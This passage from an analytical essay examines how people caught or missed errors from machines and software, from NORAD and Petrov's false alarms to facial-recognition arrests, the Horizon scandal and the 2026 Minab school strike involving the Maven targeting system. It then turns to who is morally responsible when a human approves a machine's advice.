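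A different fault occurred in June 1980. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages that reported zero missiles, and a failed chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The resulting counts were wrong, and their randomness helped to reveal the error. Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts saw different numbers, that the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and that the sensors had detected nothing.

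Even so, bomber crews had already started their engines, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. SAC then changed the instructions to require the officer, under most conditions, to check NORAD's warning against data directly from the sensors.

These officers also had plenty of practice with false signals. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events that posed no threat and 78 about detections that might have, or more than four conferences a day. People who have dismissed hundreds of alarms find it easier to doubt the next one. That doubt could be fatal in a real attack, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers would have coped with an attack that followed a burst of stray data.

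### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov had weaker evidence than the officers at NORAD. On 26 September 1983, this Soviet lieutenant colonel was in charge of a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives sunlight as the most likely cause. The sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite were in line, and high clouds above the base probably reflected enough infrared light into the satellite's sensors to look like rocket exhaust.

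In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system gave the alert its "highest" reliability rating after 28 or 29 levels of checks on the target. He found it suspicious that the alert had passed them all. All the launch reports came from one satellite viewing clouds in the same sunlight, so the later ones only appeared to confirm the first.

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he expected an American first strike to be massive, and he decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* likewise gives the radars as one of his reasons.

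The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because the radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the warning time from the radars at up to 15 minutes, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, then, the radars would also have shown nothing. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and at such odds the choice depends mostly on which mistake would be worse. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, although the protocol was to rely on the computer readouts.

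Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and the BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who traced the alarm to sunlight, disagrees. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, and the leadership would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's argument is more convincing because it is based on how the command system worked, not on what one officer feared. It suggests that Petrov, who did catch the error, was one of several people who could have.

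At the time, the army reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed investigators wanted to blame him for flaws in a system that had gone into service too soon. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not trigger false alarms from both at once.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

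Nuclear false alarms are rare and dramatic, so we can learn little from them about how often people catch ordinary errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study that question across thousands of calls.

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20. Software used administrative records to predict whether the authorities would remove each child from home and whether someone would call about the child again, then calculated the score from those predictions. The worker saw the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the case also carried the label "mandatory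 screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

For a time, some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. A parent with a criminal record, for example, could have been scored as if they had none. Some inputs also changed because a different adult was sometimes identified as the perpetrator after the call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores afterward and compared them with what workers had seen and done. They used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation.

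| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers went against 43 percent of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34 percent of all "mandatory" labels. They still followed most of the mistaken ones, but this was not necessarily an error, because the correct score might have been 17, or the caller might have described something alarming that was not in any database.

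Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. If the correct score would have made screening a case in mandatory, they screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Many of these judgements appear to have been sound. Among investigated families in the 11–15 band, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others. Scores that were too high made less difference, except in the highest band, where workers screened in fewer of the cases whose score should have been lower.

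None of this shows that workers knew a score was wrong. They had the call itself and could open the county's records, which held the correct information. The corrected score comes from those same records, so a worker who read them and ignored the score would also have seemed to correct it. But workers did not ignore the tool entirely. After it arrived, they screened in 71 percent of the highest-risk cases, up from 58 percent. They probably used both the score and the records as evidence.

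The finding has other limits. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, which made the tool's errors less dangerous. The study analyzes past events rather than a designed experiment, so it cannot separate the effects of having the records, the time to read them and the experience to interpret them. The workers had learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with the score will read the records as well. The tool also did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

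### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Police who use facial recognition can usually check other evidence too. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a collection of photographs and lists the people who look most similar. In several American cases, officers checked very little else before arresting someone on the list.

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes Jalil Richardson's case. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket car park, learned it was stolen and reported it. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed him at work there when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days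 in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

A similarity score such as 85 percent measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. If police search a million photographs, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks that much like the suspect, the search will return about ten innocent people, and the culprit may not be in the collection.

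The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that the match had been the deciding factor and described the software as one tool among many. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. In a lawsuit over a similar arrest nearby, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained why such lineups are weak evidence. When the software picks the wrong person, it will pick someone who resembles the culprit. The police then fill the rest of the lineup with photographs of people who resemble that person, not the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face is therefore likely to choose the software's candidate, and the lineup will appear to confirm the match without adding independent evidence.

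In a similar case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, of bank fraud after facial recognition software matched her to a woman on surveillance video. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge appears to have checked the match only against her social media accounts and driving licence photo. These could confirm only that she looked like the woman on the video, which the software had already established. Her bank records, which her lawyer requested after her arrest, showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee during the fraud.

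Accurate software can also lead police to an innocent person. In The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl online received photographs from a man soliciting sex. Facial recognition led Jacksonville deputies to the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager whom the newspaper calls Nick, but the sender was someone else who had taken Nick's pictures from the internet. The match was correct, but the police used it to decide who had sent the messages, so a better algorithm would not have prevented the mistake. A judge approved the arrest warrant and prosecutors took the case forward, but they relied on the same thin investigation, so their review added little protection.

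In another case, the officer had evidence that the facial recognition match was wrong. A casino in Reno, Nevada, detained Jason Killinger in 2023 because its software had matched him with a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his own photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The licence should have made the officer doubt the match. Instead, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he told his supervisor that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department, and arrested him. In January 2026 the officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

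Police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of bad facial recognition results, according to the ACLU. An error rate can't be calculated from these known cases, because nobody has matching counts of correct arrests or of mistakes that never became public.

Some places already have rules against relying on a face recognition match alone. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats a match only as a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom the city's police arrested in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the fraud charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue and held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

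### The Post Office and Horizon

Richardson, Lipps and Osorio could eventually prove they had been somewhere else. The people the British Post Office prosecuted over missing money had no such alibi, because they ran the branches where the money had supposedly gone missing.

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system that kept the accounts of its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were held responsible for any shortfall. Suppose that, according to Horizon, a branch should have held £30,000, but the safe contained £25,000. The subpostmaster might have stolen £5,000 or made a mistake, or Horizon might have got the total wrong. The cash was independent evidence that something was wrong, but it could not show which explanation was true.

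Horizon contained faults that produced false shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Any subpostmaster could report that the figures made no sense, but only someone with access to the system's records could establish why. The Post Office was also much better placed than any one branch to notice that many branches were reporting unexplained losses.

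A change in the law made the Post Office's prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly and that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 so that courts would presume a machine had been working properly at the time unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change, which took effect in the year its Horizon prosecutions began.

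A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence. Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the presumption in practice reverses the burden of proof, because the defendant has to show why the court should not trust the computer. In the Horizon cases, the prosecutor held the evidence that subpostmasters needed. The barrister Paul Marshall traces the mistake to a belief that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. If that were true, then when a subpostmaster could not identify a fault, there probably would not be one. But Horizon's bugs were dangerous because subpostmasters could not see them from the branch.

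Alan Bates and other subpostmasters brought a case in which the courts established in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable. Parliament overturned the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* puts the number at about 900, which probably includes other prosecutors' cases. The statute covers only Horizon. In May 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals by or on behalf of people convicted on evidence from older software, and the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice was looking at about 30 more cases.

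People disagree about how much the presumption is to blame. In January 2025, when the government asked for views on changing it, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. It said that no change to the presumption could stop someone misleading a court. It also warned that requiring proof that every device works could slow trials, some of which involve thousands of digital documents. It suggested that the law might treat a text message differently from a figure calculated by software.

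Dishonesty played a part, but the presumption that computers work correctly made it much more effective. If the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon worked, it would have had to produce witnesses and records to prove it, and the defence could have challenged them. The Ministry accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence. The presumption was still in force in autumn 2025, when Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform.

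### What separated the caught errors from the others

Having more time does not explain why people caught some of these errors. NORAD's officers caught theirs in less than six minutes, while the Jacksonville authorities held Richardson for 53 days and the Post Office kept prosecuting for 15 years. Having more reviewers did not guarantee that an error would be caught either, since a judge and prosecutors both approved the case against Nick.

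The clearest difference is that people who caught the error had evidence from another source and treated a conflict as a sign that the machine might be wrong. Killinger's licence was at least as good a check on the face match as the lack of any radar detection was on Petrov's satellite warning, but the officer in Reno explained it away. The Post Office treated missing cash as evidence against the subpostmaster. In both cases, the person accused had to overcome an assumption that the machine was right. In Allegheny County, workers could act on what the records showed without first proving that the score was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case.

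Other differences could explain some of this. Five missiles, or numbers that change at random, are strange enough to raise doubts, while theft from a till is ordinary. A false nuclear alarm threatened the people assessing it, but a wrongful conviction mostly harmed someone else. These cases are also well known because of how they ended, so they can't show how often people catch faulty inputs. Doubting the machine can also be a mistake, as it was for the crew of *Vincennes*, who would have done better to trust the radar data.

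Another officer on duty might have decided differently on the same evidence. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack.

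## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. An American intelligence database still listed the site as military. The site was entered into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that uses AI, which included it among the recommended targets for the first day. American commanders approved the strike.

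The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its findings, so most public knowledge of the process comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the Washington Post, CNN and Bloomberg. The fullest account is Bloomberg's from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources, who took part in the investigation, described small decisions that added up and several missed chances to prevent the strike.

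Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175, which Reuters had not confirmed when it published its investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In November 2026, *Protest performance 'Remember Minab' held in Tehran*, from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gave 168 as the total for children and adults together. The earlier figure of 168 children may therefore be a total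 misreported as a count of children, which would bring the tolls closer together.

### A record that had once been correct

The database entry was accurate when the building belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post dated the wall to 2015 and found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017, in an analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* (2026). Bloomberg describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Reuters found the same painted walls in photographs on the school's website.

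This step in the chain is the best established, because anyone can examine the images. They prove that the information existed, but they don't prove that the people choosing targets looked at it.

Keeping the record current was a human job, but it is unclear whose. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the target database, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. One of the Post's sources thought this entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

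At least one analyst noticed the change. In June Bloomberg reported that an analyst had written remarks about the site in 2019, in a digital tool that had no link to the targeting database (the Los Angeles Times ran the article as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*). The remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected the entry. The evidence for the 2019 remark is fairly good, because Bloomberg's sources knew of the investigation and the New York Times had separately reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The claim about the later reviews comes only from Bloomberg's sources, and no account of what those reviewers saw has become public.

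The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the playground were already there, so the age of the images alone is a poor explanation for the mistake. A better one may be that nobody compared the images with still older ones. Albergotti (2026) makes this point in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that a reviewer who had been told a building was military and saw only one image of it would have had little reason to doubt the label.

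The separation between the two systems was a known weakness. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it. Congress's auditors concluded in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Updating records by hand is also slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update the records of critical targets there.

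### Warnings about old records

Before the war with Iran, analysts tried to update thousands of records but ran out of time. They began with mobile targets and sites that posed a greater threat, and left fixed sites for later, according to a CNN report of 7 July cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense for missile launchers, which can move overnight, but the use of a building can also change, for example from a barracks to a school.

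According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), another summary of the CNN report, the targeting systems MIDB and MARS both flagged old information that needed updating before use, and a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. No public documents support the claim, and American officials have neither confirmed nor denied it.

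If it is correct, a person had the chance to stop the strike and a reason, though a weak one, to pause. Such a warning shows that a record is old but not whether it is wrong. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the same warning probably applied to a large part of the list and did not single out the school. Commanders may have thought of it as a general risk of going to war on short notice. But a long list of old records is still likely to contain some serious mistakes, and checking the records was the only way to find them.

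### What Maven did

Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, brings more than 150 kinds of data together on one screen, where military staff can plan a strike. The Post reported that as planning for Iran got under way, Maven suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also contained Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Albergotti describes Claude's part as scanning and summarising documents. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the combined system a larger role, writing that commanders could use it to list, say, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic value.

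Officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said the Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the site came out as a recommended first-day target. Ranking can make a wrong label more dangerous. The naval label probably helped move the school to the front of the list. If the database had listed it as a disused warehouse, it might have stayed far down the list for weeks, and someone might have checked it in that time.

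Some details remain unsettled. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and could not say whether the Americans had confused the two. The Post describes Maven as issuing coordinates during planning, while Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Centcom officers created the coordinates for this strike from the DIA's outdated data. Both accounts could be true if the officers created the coordinates in Maven.

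A "recommended" target could also mean that Maven proposed the site without prompting, or only that it sorted a list people had already drawn up. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. That makes the second possibility more likely but doesn't prove it. The Post also reported that hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the weeks before the attack, and its source did not know whether the school was among them.

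The most specific criticism of how people used Maven is that, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

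Palantir's answer may be right about the contract without correcting the staff's mistake. If the people using a system believe that it checks the data, and the people who make it believe that checking is the user's job, nobody checks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5 percent of the records behind 1,000 targets are wrong. Staff who believe that the software catches 90 percent of such errors will expect only about five wrong records among 1,000 unflagged targets. If the software doesn't look for such errors, the absence of a flag is no evidence that a record is right, and the real number is 50. Skitka's students made similar errors of omission, but they knew that their aid was supposed to announce problems, whereas Maven's users may have wrongly assumed that theirs was.

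The expectation that Maven would flag old records is stranger because the database already did so, and commanders went ahead despite its warnings. The two accounts are compatible, because they concern different people and perhaps different stages of the work. If Maven did not display the database's warnings, its users could easily have assumed that the records were current.

### A thousand targets in a day

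The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise them. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The pressure to move quickly came from people, and the software made it possible to produce a list that fast. Checking whether a building is still a barracks does not get faster in the same way unless someone gives that job to software too.

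The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose work might have slowed things down. After an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, it had built up teams to reduce civilian harm by mapping where civilians were and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported in March that the administration had ended the programme in 2025. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

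Several outlets report the same numbers for these cuts, but their effect on this strike is uncertain. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials cited by Bloomberg attributed that partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning, so a larger team might have been left out as well. The review was routine in recent years but never compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site. One person would have struggled to review every target. Even at ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which is roughly four working weeks for one person or two working days for ten.

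The Post describes a long-standing process in which legal advisers then review each target and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved this one. A commander can also order an additional step called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting might well have brought the 2019 remark to light. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". But American doctrine makes it optional, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom carried it out. By contrast, Strategic Air Command made a comparable check the norm after its false alarm of June 1980.

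### How the explanation changed

In the first days after the strike, many people suspected that an AI model had chosen the school. The timing encouraged this suspicion. Anthropic had just refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had moved to end its business with the company, yet within hours the military was using Claude in Iran. An article in Prospect states as fact that AI tools identified the school as a target. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the strikes.

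The question was reasonable, but the inference behind the suspicion was weak. The military used AI to help select and rank targets, and the school was a target, but that doesn't mean AI made it one, because the wrong label came from a database that people maintained.

By mid-March the explanation had shifted from AI to human error. On 11 March the New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it human error in wartime. A week later Albergotti reported that the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists were at fault. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. On 26 March Kevin Baker made a similar case in a Guardian article, excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. He traced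 the strike to a DIA database that nobody had updated after the building became a school.

These articles corrected a mistake, and later reporting has supported what they said about the database. The claim that humans were to blame *instead of* AI went further than the evidence. Albergotti's sources were former officials and people who knew aspects of the campaign, and much of what they described was how reviewers normally handle a target of this kind. They could not say whether anyone had followed the normal practice. His argument about what AI could have done can also be used against the claim. If software could have found the school with an internet search, it matters that the military had powerful software in the middle of its targeting process and did not use it for that.

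In the summer reports, the blame shifted within the human side of the process. Reports in June blamed the unconnected databases and the analysts who had looked at the site without correcting the entry. Reports in July blamed senior commanders, who had proceeded despite the warnings. In September, officials cited by Bloomberg again named the machine as one of several causes, saying that some staff had relied on it too heavily.

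That last account alleges that people checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. It does not allege, as the original suspicion did, that Claude or another model misidentified the school as a base. An AI system can contribute to an error in this way even if its code works as intended. On this account, the error can't be attributed to only the AI or only the people, because Maven's effect depended on what its users believed about it.

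### The unpublished report

An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Centcom has kept since. Cohen found that by early July the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, normally from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of Cohen's sources described the Pentagon as being in "damage control". A US official instead said that the independent investigation replaced that stage so that no agency involved in the strike would judge itself. This is a fair reason to keep the DIA from leading the inquiry, though Cohen's source said that the investigation and the assessment could have gone ahead together.

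In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth meant to hold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the elections at the earliest (published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement. The elections passed without a release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, noted that officials had still not named the causes of the strike, and no news of publication had appeared by early December. In a separate inquiry, United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war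 crime.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Maven now does something close to what staff had wrongly expected of it. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, updating a section on reducing civilian injuries and on the criteria for positively identifying a target. In June it introduced an effort to use AI agents for such problems, with something like an automatic check of targets against public sites such as Google Maps.

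An automatic comparison with public maps would probably have helped in Minab, where the playground had been on Google Earth for years. It would help less with a school that had opened a month earlier or had never appeared online. Staff who know that Maven now looks for errors will also have more reason to trust a target it has not flagged, and may check even less carefully themselves. Relying on the software this way is acceptable if someone has measured how many errors it misses. The revised doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source, and target vetting is still optional.

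### Influence or control

No public evidence suggests that Maven controlled the strike in the full sense. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and no account of the Minab strike contradicts this. People set the priorities, reviewed the list and approved the target.

There is good evidence that Maven influenced the strike. It produced recommendations that included the site, and according to people who investigated the strike, some staff relied on the system more than they should have. The size of its influence is less clear, because the same wrong record could have led to the same strike without Maven. Human planners with a paper copy of the database would also have found a Guard naval facility listed in Minab, but they would have worked through the list more slowly and might not have reached this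 site on the first day. Maven may have affected the choice of this building less than it affected the number of buildings that people had to check at once.

The evidence leaves open the possibility of de facto control. The process easily meets the test of authority. Time was short, but the figures are for how long it took to prepare the list, and a commander could in principle have spent an hour on one target. The process looks weakest on information. Outside evidence was plentiful and free, but if the analysts, lawyers and commanders all worked from the same database entry, adding reviewers did not add sources. The options came from human priorities, the old target list and Maven's ranking, in proportions that nobody has made public. There was heavy pressure to deliver targets, though there are no reports that anyone was penalized for removing one.

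Records that the Pentagon presumably holds could settle much of this. Maven's logs might show whether it proposed the site or merely sorted it, how long each reviewer had the file open, and whether they opened anything else. The most useful records would show how many recommended targets people removed, and why. If reviewers removed 100 sites from a list of 1,100 after finding problems with them, they were exercising real judgement and missed this one. If they removed none and spent a minute on each, the recommendation probably decided the result. Even then, it would matter whether reviewers could have removed a target if they had objected.

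Humans had authority over the strike and approved it, but that doesn't explain why the approval step failed to stop it. There are at least three possible explanations. The commander may have seen the warning about old data and accepted the risk, which would call for rules that a commander cannot waive to save time. The warning may have stopped with someone lower down, so that the commander approved a target that looked sound. That would call for a system that carries warnings through to the final approval screen. Or the commander may have seen no problem and assumed that Maven, or one of the many people earlier in the process, would have caught any. The remedy then would be to tell everyone in the process exactly what the software checks, and to assign a named person to check the rest.

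## Who is morally responsible when the machine only advised

Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say who deserves blame for the strike in Minab, because too little is public about what each person knew. An invented case is easier to start with because all the facts are available. A tenant asks his city for help with the rent. Software compares his application with tax records, estimates an 82 percent chance that the claim is fraudulent, and recommends refusal because the city's cut-off is 75 percent. An official sees the recommendation and approves the refusal, and the tenant loses his flat. Weeks later he proves that the software had attached another man's income to his file because the two men have the same name. His payslips were in the application, but the official had not opened them.

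Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone: the person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides the second condition into knowing what one is doing, why it matters morally, what may follow from it and what else one could do. The official knew that she was refusing a claim, that a refusal can cost a tenant his home and that she could have granted the money, but she did not know that the income belonged to somebody else.

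Mistakes of fact are often good excuses. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who puts sugar in the tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. Few philosophers dispute that such ignorance is an excuse if it is blameless. So we need to know whether the official's ignorance was blameless and how much control she really had.

### She could have refused

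The case against the official is that nobody forced her to approve the refusal, the city employed her partly to catch such mistakes, and the evidence was in the file. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith calls the earlier failure that causes the ignorance a "benighting act", such as throwing away a manual without reading it. The official's benighting act was closing the file without opening the payslips.

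Michael Zimmerman and, later, Gideon Rosen raised an objection that would excuse almost everyone in her position. If blame requires awareness, then blame for a benighting act requires it too. The official is to blame for skipping the payslips only if she knew at the time that she should read them. Suppose she didn't, because her trainer had told her that the software checks incomes. Perhaps she should have questioned the trainer, but she is to blame for not doing so only if she knew that she should. The chain can end only at a moment when she did something she believed was wrong, all things considered, and careless people rarely have such moments.

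Most philosophers think this conclusion is mistaken, though they disagree about why. Alexander Guerrero argues that being aware of a risk can be enough to make someone blameworthy. If the official knew that scores are sometimes wrong and that a wrong refusal could make someone homeless, she had a reason to hold back, even if she never thought she was doing anything wrong. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable when it comes from a vice such as laziness or overconfidence and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. George Sher goes further and argues that blame doesn't require awareness. He describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children, gets caught up in a dispute at the school and forgets the dog. She bears the dog no ill will, but she seems blameworthy because she should and could have remembered it.

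Neil Levy replies to FitzPatrick that it is unreasonable to expect people to act on reasons they cannot see from their own perspective. This objection is serious when someone's whole moral outlook is mistaken. It is less serious in the official's case, because she already knows from her job that tenants' incomes matter and that she is supposed to judge their claims.

Sher's standard seems the most useful for people at work, but "could have known" depends heavily on the workload. Suppose the official handles 40 recommended refusals a day, one in 50 is wrong, and comparing a file with its payslips takes five minutes. Checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes a day and would catch about four wrong refusals a week. That is roughly four hours of work per wrong refusal, which seems worthwhile to keep someone in their home. If she has time for this, she should have checked. If the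 office allows her one minute per case, she could not have checked them all, and the most anyone can reasonably blame her for is failing to protest. She may also not know the error rate, since only the city can measure it.

An official who never opens payslips is just as careless in the 49 cases where the score is right as in the one where it is wrong. Whether her omission hurts somebody depends on whether the record is faulty, so a city that disciplines her only after a tenant proves an error is punishing her partly for bad luck.

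### The official as a crumple zone

When a complex system fails, people who had limited control over it can take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

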